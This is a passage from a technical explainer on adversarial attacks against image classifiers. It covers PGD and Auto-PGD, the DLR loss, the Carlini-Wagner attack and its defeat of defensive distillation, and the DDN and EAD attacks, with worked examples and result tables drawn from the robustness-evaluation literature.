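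Agreement between the 100,000 runs is limited evidence because they all used the same method and loss, so they could all miss the same higher-loss points. Even small differences in loss can also determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified. In the MNIST results above, adding 20 restarts to 40-step PGD lowered accuracy by a further 2.8 points.

Croce and Hein (2020) tested this claim independently in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked 49 published networks with several versions of PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts, and with AutoAttack, which combines improved forms of PGD with two other methods. The claim held up well for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The best version of PGD left it with 44.81% accuracy, and AutoAttack left it with 44.04%. The previously reported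 accuracy under attack was 47.04%, so most of the drop came from running PGD more thoroughly.

The MNIST network did less well. Its accuracy was at least 90.29% under PGD but 88.56% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. This undercuts the hope of Mądry and colleagues that training against PGD would protect a network from all the attacks then known, though it does not contradict the claim, which covers only attacks that use gradients.

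The reason may lie in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set all pixels below some threshold to zero. The gradient with respect to such a pixel is zero, so PGD's gradient steps leave it unchanged, whereas a random change can push it past the threshold. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it. Thresholding alone does not make a network robust, however. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

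The claim fails badly for some other defences. The table below gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks at an epsilon of about 8/255. It covers the network of Mądry and colleagues and defences by Zhang and Wang (2019), Mustafa and others (2019), Atzmon and others (2019) and Pang and others (2020).

| Network | PGD on cross-entropy, step ε/4 | PGD on cross-entropy, step 2ε | PGD on the margin, step ε/4 | AutoAttack |
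|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.83% | 46.46% | 45.82% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Wang | 66.79% | 57.31% | 55.30% | 36.64% |
| Mustafa and others | 13.79% | 4.39% | 14.75% | 0.28% |
| Atzmon and others | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.28% | 40.22% |
| Pang and others | 85.73% | 85.67% | 0.54% | 0.00% |

PGD on the margin is also a first-order attack, yet on the network of Pang and others it removes nearly all of the robustness that PGD on cross-entropy seems to show. Even if PGD finds nearly the highest cross-entropy that gradients can reach, using a different loss may cause far more errors. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that PGD is close to the best gradient attack on networks trained against PGD, where the gradient remains a useful guide.

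### Steps that are too long, too short or too few

No single step size suits every network. A step of 2ε works slightly worse than ε/4 against the network of Mądry and colleagues, but it leaves the network of Mustafa and others with less than a third of the accuracy that ε/4 does. Under an L-infinity limit, a step of 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range, wherever it was before. The search then jumps between corners of the permitted region, which Croce and Hein compare to an "informed random search". This works well on networks whose local gradient is misleading, but on most others it skips over better points.

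Steps can also be too small and too few to cross the permitted region. Crossing it means changing a value by 2ε, which takes at least 2ε/α steps. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, which can move a value by at most 0.4 in a range 0.6 wide. Their seven steps on CIFAR-10 can move it by at most 14/255 in a range 16/255 wide. A run that starts near one edge therefore cannot reach the opposite edge, which may partly explain why 100 steps lowered MNIST accuracy further than 40.

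Adding steps helps only up to a point. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes. Except at extremely small step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than an adaptive step size could reach. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A flat loss curve shows only that this search has stopped making progress, as in the cycle above.

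The sign function adds to the problem because it keeps the step the same length however small the gradient becomes. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out that taking the sign is the same as dividing each gradient value by its own current size, which can prevent convergence even on simple convex problems. They divide by a running average over past steps instead. They prove that this converges on convex problems, though neural networks are not convex, and report that the resulting perturbations transfer better to other networks.

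### When cross-entropy saturates

The results for Atzmon and others have a different cause. The computed gradient was almost entirely zero, so changing the step size made no difference.

The three-input classifier can show how this happens. Multiply all its logits by 200. Every prediction stays the same, and (0.39, 0.61, 0.39) still fools it, but the margin at the starting point rises from 0.7 to 140. The probability of the wrong class is now about e^-140, or 10^-61. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is minus this probability times the gradient of the margin:

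-10^-61 × (800, -400, 200)

In exact arithmetic the signs would still be right, and an L-infinity attack uses only the signs. But networks typically run in single precision, which cannot represent numbers this small and rounds them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started. A random start may land where the margin is small enough for the gradient not to round to zero. The gradient of the margin itself is (800, -400, 200), which single precision can represent.

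Croce and Hein confirmed this on the network of Atzmon and others by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD on cross-entropy. The division cannot change any prediction, but it removed the zeros from the gradient and lowered the measured robust accuracy towards its true level.

The margin is less fragile, but it also grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

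DLR = -(true class's logit - highest other logit) / (highest logit - third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class true, the loss is -(5 - 3)/(5 - 1) = -0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 200 gives -400/800, which is still -0.5, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss either. The loss is positive only if the model misclassifies the input, so raising it directly serves the attacker's goal. The loss requires at least three classes.

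### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's other remedy is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, so the user only has to choose the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε so the search can cover a wide area, and it shrinks when progress stalls. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they get closer together as the search narrows. The step is halved if either of these holds:

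- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. These rules would detect the cycle in the curved example. Only every second step lowers the margin, so the success rate is 50%. Ignoring momentum, five steps of size 0.02 from the best point in the cycle, (0.02, -0.01), reach an adversarial example.

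Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on the 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. On cross-entropy, it beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mostly networks for which a constant step of 2ε worked best, a sign of gradient masking. Average robust accuracy shows how much each change contributed:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
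|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by more than four points, while adapting the step lowered it by one or two. A few networks with saturated losses account for much of that difference. DLR and the margin loss perform similarly on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

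Neither remedy helps if the gradient carries little information. Xiao and others (2020) built a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 32.38%, whereas a long run of Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

### Does the path of an attack reveal robustness?

A PGD run produces a whole series of points, but evaluations normally use only the outcome. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path shows how robust a model is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version normally and two on a mixture of clean images and 20-step PGD examples, at epsilons of 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts was:

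| Training | Clean images | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded a single PGD run for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, tracking the loss, the cosine between successive gradients, and the step at which the model first made an error. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, and their average final losses differed by only 0.052. Since their robust accuracies differ by 60 points, Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor indicator of robustness.

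That comparison mixes results from two epsilons. The paths come from attacks at 0.1, but the 60-point gap appears only at 0.2. At 0.1, the two models are 2.28 points apart, so we should expect similar loss curves.

Durgule also reports that the step at which an image is first misclassified clearly separates the models. But the accuracies at 0.1 imply that about 85% and 89% of the images classified correctly before the attack are still classified correctly after three restarts, so most images never fail in either model. Counting the images that are still classified correctly at the last step is nearly the same as measuring robust accuracy.

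The gradient result is more informative. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two are almost equally accurate under attack at 0.1. In the FGSM training runs described earlier, a related measure collapsed when the model lost all robustness. Here the model with the lower value scores slightly better, so low alignment alone does not show that a model is weak. Alternatively, PGD may search less effectively where the gradient keeps turning, in which case 75.26% may be too high. Durgule tested one small network on one dataset and ran no other attack that could settle the question.

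## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack find the smallest change?

While PGD works within a fixed epsilon, the Carlini-Wagner attack addresses the minimum-norm problem, here with a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model classifying x + δ as t and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

Gradient descent cannot use the first condition as it stands. The predicted class either is t or isn't, so a small change to the input usually makes no difference to it, and there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a loss f that is positive until the model returns t. In the L2 version of the attack, they minimise a weighted sum:

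‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), subject to every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

The constant c sets the price of missing the target class. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a similar sum with cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner's most important change was to build the loss from logits:

f(x') = max( highest logit among the other classes - logit of t, -κ )

Here κ (kappa) is the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, the loss falls until the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes, then stays at zero. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher. For an untargeted attack, the margin replaces the difference in logits. Carlini and Wagner mostly use κ = 0, which gives the smallest perturbations. A higher κ gives larger perturbations that are more likely to fool a second model as well.

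### The search for c

On the three-input classifier with κ = 0, the attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0). While the margin is positive, the gradient of this sum is 2δ + c(4, -2, 1). Setting it to zero gives

δ = -c(4, -2, 1)/2, which leaves a margin of 0.7 - 10.5c

With c = 0.04, the margin at the optimum is 0.28 and the attack fails, because a larger perturbation would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the loss term. The optimum reaches the boundary at c = 1/15, where the perturbation is (-0.133, 0.067, -0.033) and its L2 norm is 0.153. The boundary is a tie, so a real attack has to go slightly further. FGSM's perturbation of (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1) has a larger L2 norm, 0.173, but a smaller L-infinity norm, which is the norm FGSM limits.

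Since nobody knows the right c in advance, the attack finds it by binary search. Suppose that it has failed at 0.04 and succeeded at 0.10. It then tries the midpoint, and keeps halving the interval between the highest failure and the lowest success:

| c | Margin at the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.28 | Fails |
| 0.10 | 0 | Succeeds |
| 0.07 | 0 | Succeeds |
| 0.055 | 0.12 | Fails |
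| 0.0625 | 0.04 | Fails |
| 0.06625 | 0.004 | Fails |

In this example, every c above 1/15 has the same optimum, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary and the distance term pulls the perturbation back. However, the attack searches for that optimum by gradient descent, and a large c makes the early steps far too long. With c = 10 and a step of 0.01 times the gradient, the first step changes the inputs by (-0.4, 0.2, -0.1), three times the necessary distance. The distance term then shrinks the perturbation by only 2% per step, so it takes 55 steps to return to the boundary. This only wastes time in a linear model, but in a neural network the long first step also commits the search to the initial gradient's direction, and a closer boundary may lie elsewhere.

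Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and it always succeeded when c was above 1 but with larger perturbations. Choosing the smallest c that works gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

### Keeping pixels in range

The other condition is that every value must stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips the input after each step, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry over momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each value of the new image as

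x'i = (tanh(wi) + 1)/2

and let the optimiser change w. The tanh function always lies between -1 and 1, so any w gives a valid image. In the three-input example, each input starts at 0.5, where w is 0. Lowering x1 to 0.367 means lowering w1 to about -0.27. Near the ends of the range, w has to change much more for the same effect: the slope of x' with respect to w is 0.5 at x' = 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.99.

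Carlini and Wagner compared tanh with clipping after each step and with clipping inside the loss. Clipping inside the loss did worst, because a value far outside the range no longer affects the loss and its gradient is zero. With the logit loss, the average L2 norms on MNIST were 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss. Tanh is convenient, but the attack is about as strong with clipping after each step.

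The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which gives each variable its own step size based on its past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good perturbations, but more slowly. Because all three can get stuck in a local minimum, the attack can also restart from random points no further from the original input than the best adversarial example found so far.

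### Why logits work better than probabilities

The loss made far more difference. Carlini and Wagner tried seven, each on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with 20 values of c and 10,000 Adam steps for each value. With tanh and randomly chosen target classes, they got these results:

| Loss | Average L2 norm when successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Highest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
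| Smoothed version of the same difference | 3.47 | 44% |
| Amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Highest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed version of the same difference | 3.53 | 100% |

The formula printed for the fifth loss takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so the loss's exact form is uncertain. The second loss has the smallest average perturbation, but that average leaves out the 56% of cases in which it failed, presumably the harder ones. Among the four losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy did worst. When the attacker had to hit the hardest target class for each image, the average perturbation was 7.76 with cross-entropy and 6.03 with the logit difference.

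Carlini and Wagner trace this to c. A single value of c works throughout a search only if the loss and the distance keep roughly the same relative weight. The target's logit rises almost linearly on the way to the adversarial example, so its slope hardly changes. Its probability follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. Moving the image at all therefore takes an enormous c, which makes the distance term negligible once the curve steepens. For cross-entropy, the average gradient was 2^-20 at the original image and 2^-1 at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. For the loss based on a probability of 0.5, the best c averaged a million.

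### Other norms, and the first results

The L0 version tries to change as few pixels as possible. It runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to the result, bars the least useful pixel from changing, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. In the three-input example, x3 contributes least, so the attack holds it constant first. The L2 attack then finds the change (-0.14, 0.07, 0). Next the attack holds x2 constant too, and changing x1 alone by -0.175 still reaches the boundary.

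The L-infinity version has a different problem because it counts only the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks one change while another grows past it, and the two can alternate indefinitely. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold, τ. They start with τ at 1 and lower it by 10% each time all changes fall below it.

All three versions succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under L2, they mainly compared their attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly steps to where the nearest decision boundary would be if the network were linear. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.85, compared with 0.17 for Carlini-Wagner with the easiest target class. The L-infinity version did not clearly improve on iterated FGSM. For the easiest class on CIFAR-10, its perturbations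 averaged 0.0092, slightly larger than iterated FGSM's 0.0078.

The gap between Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool may depend largely on how each attack was set up. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network of the same design and used a different implementation of DeepFool. Its average change was 0.180, against 0.154 for Carlini-Wagner. But DeepFool failed on a quarter of their MNIST images, while Carlini-Wagner failed on none.

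### How the attack broke defensive distillation

Papernot and others had proposed defensive distillation as a way to make any network robust by retraining it once. It uses a softmax with a "temperature" T, which divides all logits by T before turning them into probabilities. The defender:

1. trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100;
2. records the probabilities it gives for each training image;
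3. trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature;
4. uses the second network at a temperature of 1.

Training on the recorded probabilities, which contain more information than plain labels, was meant to keep the second network from overfitting and remove its blind spots. In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

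The temperature explains most of this. Training a network with its logits divided by 100 makes them about 100 times larger, and step 4 then removes the division. Carlini and Wagner measured the L1 norm of the logits, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Logits this large saturate the cross-entropy loss, so its gradient usually rounds to zero, as later happened with PGD on the network of Atzmon and others.

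A loss based on logits avoids this because it doesn't use the softmax, and the binary search over c adjusts for the change of scale. If the logits of the three-input classifier are 100 times larger, the optimum reaches the boundary at c = 1/1500 instead of 1/15, and the perturbation stays the same.

Carlini and Wagner distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at a temperature of 100 and attacked them with all three versions. Every attack succeeded. With random target classes, the average perturbation sizes were:

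| Norm and data | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L0, MNIST | 16 pixels | 19 pixels |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the size of the L2 perturbations (a correlation of -0.05). But on CIFAR-10, the L2 and L-infinity perturbations were more than three-quarters larger with distillation. Distillation may have made that network somewhat harder to fool, but far less than an attack success rate of 0.5% suggested.

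Defensive distillation could be broken without a new attack. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs and made two other small changes to a standard attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Shrinking the softmax inputs did not make FGSM succeed, though, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Vanishing gradients therefore do not fully explain why one-step attacks fail against this defence.

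### What the search costs

The attack is slow because it repeats a long descent for each value of c. Rony and colleagues ran it untargeted with its usual settings of nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. Even with early stopping, it computed an average of 54,007 gradients on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours on one graphics card. This is fast enough for testing a finished model but too slow for adversarial training.

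Shortening the search makes the results depend heavily on the settings. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2^-11 to 2^5 between images, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. They then limited the attack to 100 steps and tuned its step size and starting c for each dataset. With all 100 steps on a single c, it reached the least likely class on only 31.7% of MNIST images. Splitting the steps evenly across four values of c raised this to 69.9%, but the perturbations were about twice as large as in the full attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) had to cut the default number of steps to fit the attack into the *AttackBench* budget of 2,000 passes through the model. They also found a library version that runs two backward passes per step when one is enough.

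The attack is also poorly suited to a fixed epsilon. Suppose a defence is claimed to be robust up to an L2 norm of 1.5. A perturbation of 1.4 is enough to disprove this, but Carlini-Wagner keeps searching for a smaller one. If the search ends at 1.6, the image counts as robust, even though PGD would have taken all its steps inside the limit and might have found an error there. The attack must also use the same norm as the limit. On the three-input classifier, the L2 attack changes x1 by 0.133, which exceeds an L-infinity limit of 0.11, although FGSM can fool the classifier within that limit.

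### Separating direction from length

Rony and colleagues removed the weight c altogether. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) uses the gradient only to choose a direction, and sets the length of the perturbation by a simple rule:

1. Start at the original image with a trial length of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, rescale it to a chosen step size and add it to the perturbation.
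3. If the current point already fools the model, shorten the trial length by 5%. If not, lengthen it by 5%.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the trial length, clip the image to the range from 0 to 1, and return to step 2.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it finds. The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Rescaling the gradient matters because the cross-entropy gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during a search, making it hard to choose a single step size.

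On the three-input classifier, the direction is right from the first step, so only the length needs adjusting. The length rises to 1.05, then falls by 5% per step until it reaches 0.1495 at step 39, which is just too short to succeed. The attack then alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly shrink. By step 60 the shortest successful length is 0.1531, within 0.3% of the true minimum.

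Results for untargeted attacks on ordinary networks were similar or better than Carlini-Wagner's at a small fraction of the cost:

| Data | Attack | Gradients | Average L2 norm | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 1.396 | 857 s |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | DDN | 1,000 | 1.424 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 0.154 | 1,793 s |
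| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 1,000 | 0.148 | 48 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 0.469 | 127,756 s |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.383 | 594 s |
| ImageNet | DDN | 1,000 | 0.362 | 5,934 s |

Both attacks succeeded on every image, except that DDN with 100 steps missed 0.4% of the ImageNet images. Carlini-Wagner found slightly smaller changes in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 (0.280 against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 steps). On ImageNet, its changes were larger than DDN's by a wider margin, which suggests that settings chosen for small images do not work as well on larger ones.

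Neither attack reliably finds the true minimum. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with an L2 limit of 1.5, Carlini-Wagner left 73.0% accuracy and DDN left 69.9%. Keeping the smallest perturbation found by Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool for each image lowered accuracy to 67.3%. DDN also returns to using the cross-entropy loss. If a saturated network's gradient has already rounded to zero, rescaling it cannot help, so DDN could fail where Carlini-Wagner would still work.

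DDN was fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on DDN examples, and it kept 67.6% accuracy when perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against L-infinity perturbations.

Among single minimum-norm attacks under L2, DDN still has the strongest evidence in its favor. Cinà and colleagues ranked it first on ImageNet and level with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, though Rony co-wrote both their study and the paper that introduced DDN. Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size, which fits DDN's design.

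Combinations of attacks do better still, and the best recent one doesn't include DDN. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide a budget of up to 12,000 passes among a pool of minimum-norm attacks that included DDN but not Carlini-Wagner. For L2 it chose three others: primal-dual gradient descent, an augmented Lagrangian method called ALMA, and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. The first two keep a weighted objective like Carlini and Wagner's but adjust the weight during a single run, while the third raises and lowers its limit much as DDN does. At the usual L2 limits, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models the algorithm had not seen. This doesn't show that each of the three beats DDN on its own, since the algorithm favors attacks that succeed where the others fail. The pool's version of DDN also had no random restarts, while primal-dual gradient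 descent used a large part of its budget on them.

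## What does the Elastic Net attack gain by changing fewer pixels?

The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to change a great many pixels slightly, because a squared L2 cost makes tiny changes almost free. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 cost, which leaves many pixels exactly as they were. Their elastic-net attack on deep neural networks (EAD) minimises

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖² + β · ‖δ‖₁, subject to every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

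Here f is the Carlini-Wagner loss on the logits, ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 norm, and β (beta) sets the weight of the L1 penalty. The attack's name comes from statistics, where an "elastic net" combines the same two penalties to select the relevant variables in a regression.

Changing an input by 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the squared L2 term, so with this penalty alone, some small change lowers the total objective for any input that affects the loss at all. The L1 term adds β per unit of change, even for very small changes, so an input stays at its original value unless changing it lowers c · f by more than β per unit of change.

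On the three-input classifier, whose margin has the gradient (4, -2, 1), the optimal change to input i has the size

|δi| = max(c · |gradient i| - β, 0) / 2

as long as the margin is not yet negative. With β = 0.1, the smallest c that reaches the decision boundary is 0.1. The sizes are then (0.4 - 0.1)/2 = 0.15 for x1, (0.2 - 0.1)/2 = 0.05 for x2 and zero for x3, so the perturbation is (-0.15, 0.05, 0). With β = 0.35, c has to rise to 0.175, and only x1 is worth changing. Raising β further makes no difference to the solution.

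| Method | Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1) | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.100 |
| Carlini-Wagner | (-0.133, 0.067, -0.033) | 0.233 | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| EAD, β = 0.1 | (-0.15, 0.05, 0) | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.150 |
| EAD, β = 0.35 | (-0.175, 0, 0) | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

All four perturbations bring the margin to exactly zero. FGSM has the smallest L-infinity norm, Carlini-Wagner the smallest L2 norm, and EAD with β = 0.35 the smallest L1 norm. EAD with β = 0.1 does not have the smallest value for any of these norms, but it has the smallest value of ‖δ‖² + 0.1 · ‖δ‖₁, which is what it minimises.

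### Shrinking and thresholding

Plain gradient descent rarely brings a change to exactly zero, because the slope of the L1 penalty jumps from -β to β there. If an input value has changed by 0.001 and the next step moves it by -0.003, the change becomes -0.002, and a later step may push it back. Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution does not remove this jump. It also makes the L1 term a more complicated function of the variables being optimised, so the simple fix below no longer applies.

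Chen and colleagues instead use the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which handles the two parts of the objective separately. Each iteration does the following:

1. Take a gradient step on the smooth part, c · f + ‖δ‖².
2. Move every input back towards its original value by a fixed amount, the threshold. Any input that is within the threshold of its original value returns to it exactly.
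3. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose that c, β and the step size α are all 0.1 in the three-input example. The right threshold is then 0.01, as explained below. The first gradient step changes the inputs by (-0.04, 0.02, -0.01), and shrinking these changes by the threshold leaves (-0.03, 0.01, 0). After the second iteration, the perturbation is (-0.054, 0.018, 0). Each iteration covers a fifth of the remaining distance to (-0.15, 0.05, 0) and returns x3 to its original value.

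EAD uses an accelerated form, FISTA, which computes each gradient at a point slightly beyond the current one:

y(k+1) = x(k+1) + k/(k+3) · (x(k+1) - x(k))

In the example, the second iteration (k = 1) adds a quarter of the latest move, so the attack computes the next gradient at a perturbation of (-0.06, 0.02, 0). The fraction rises towards one during the run, which carries the search further in directions where it keeps making progress. On convex problems, FISTA has the best possible convergence rate for a method that uses only gradients. Neural networks are not convex, so EAD has no such guarantee.

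### A missing step size

A gradient step of size α minimises a linear approximation of the smooth part plus a penalty on the move, equal to its squared length divided by 2α. Adding the L1 term and multiplying everything by α gives a separate problem for each input:

minimise ½(d - u)² + αβ|d|

where u is the input's change after the gradient step and d is the change to keep. For positive d, the slope is d - u + αβ, which is zero at d = u - αβ. If u lies between -αβ and αβ, the best choice is d = 0. The textbook threshold is therefore αβ, which gives the 0.01 in the example.

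Chen and colleagues give the threshold as β, and their proof that the step is optimal omits α from the same expression. This threshold is correct for a different objective, in which the L1 weight is β/α. Their usual settings are β = 0.001 and an initial step size of 0.01, so the search starts with an L1 weight of 0.1, a hundred times the stated weight, which then grows as the step size shrinks. The independent attack library torchattacks also uses a threshold of β. With its default schedule of 100 steps, the L1 weight rises from 0.1 to 1.

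On the three-input classifier, a threshold of 0.1 with a step size of 0.1 gives an L1 weight of 1. Thresholding erases every change until c exceeds 0.25, so the attack stays at the original input. Once c reaches about 0.34, the attack finds (-0.175, 0, 0) instead of the intended (-0.15, 0.05, 0).

This doesn't invalidate the adversarial examples, since the attack runs the model to check each one. But it does change what β means, and halving the step size now doubles the weight on L1 distortion. It also affects Chen and colleagues' comparison with the tanh method. They ran both on the same objective, with values of β from 0 to 0.01, and reported that tanh was insensitive to β. The tanh version applies β at face value, however, while a threshold of β makes the weight at least a hundred times larger. The table lines up their average L1 norms by the weight at the start of the search, assuming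 that their experiments used the step as printed:

| L1 weight | Tanh, MNIST | EAD, MNIST | Tanh, CIFAR-10 | EAD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 22.60 | 13.35 | 12.24 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 20.98 | 11.51 | 10.40 |
| 0.1 | Not tested | 17.40 | Not tested | 8.18 |
| 1 | Not tested | 13.56 | Not tested | 8.11 |

EAD is still ahead at a weight of 0.01, but by much less than the original comparison suggests. Chen and colleagues never tried tanh at the weights where EAD did best. There are good reasons to expect shrinkage-thresholding to work better, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

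### Choosing the final example

An EAD run usually finds many successful adversarial examples, and Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing between them. The elastic-net (EN) rule selects the one with the smallest ‖δ‖² + β · ‖δ‖₁, and the L1 rule selects the one with the smallest L1 norm. If a run on the three-input classifier with β = 0.1 had found the perturbations (-0.15, 0.05, 0) and (-0.175, 0, 0), the EN rule would select the first, with a score of 0.045 against 0.048, and the L1 rule would select the second.

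At β = 0.001, the EN rule is close to an L2 rule. A typical result on MNIST has an L1 norm of 17.4 and an L2 norm of 2.0, so the L1 term adds about 0.017 to the score and the squared L2 term adds about 4. The rule therefore picks the example with nearly the smallest L2 norm from a set that the search has already pushed towards small L1 norms.

A larger β does not always reduce L1 distortion. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the average L1 norm fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive shrinking. They used 0.001 in their main comparison because it lowered the L1 norm substantially without raising the L2 and L∞ norms much.

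### EAD against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. All attacks were targeted. EAD and Carlini-Wagner each searched over nine values of c, with 1,000 steps per value and a confidence κ of zero. For FGSM and its iterative version, they used a grid search to find the smallest epsilon that worked on each image. The iterative version took ten steps per epsilon, so it computed 10,000 gradients in total, slightly more than EAD's 9,000.

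With random target classes, these were the average norms:

| Data | Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterative FGSM | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| MNIST | EAD, EN rule | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| MNIST | EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM | 33.30 | 0.680 | 0.018 |
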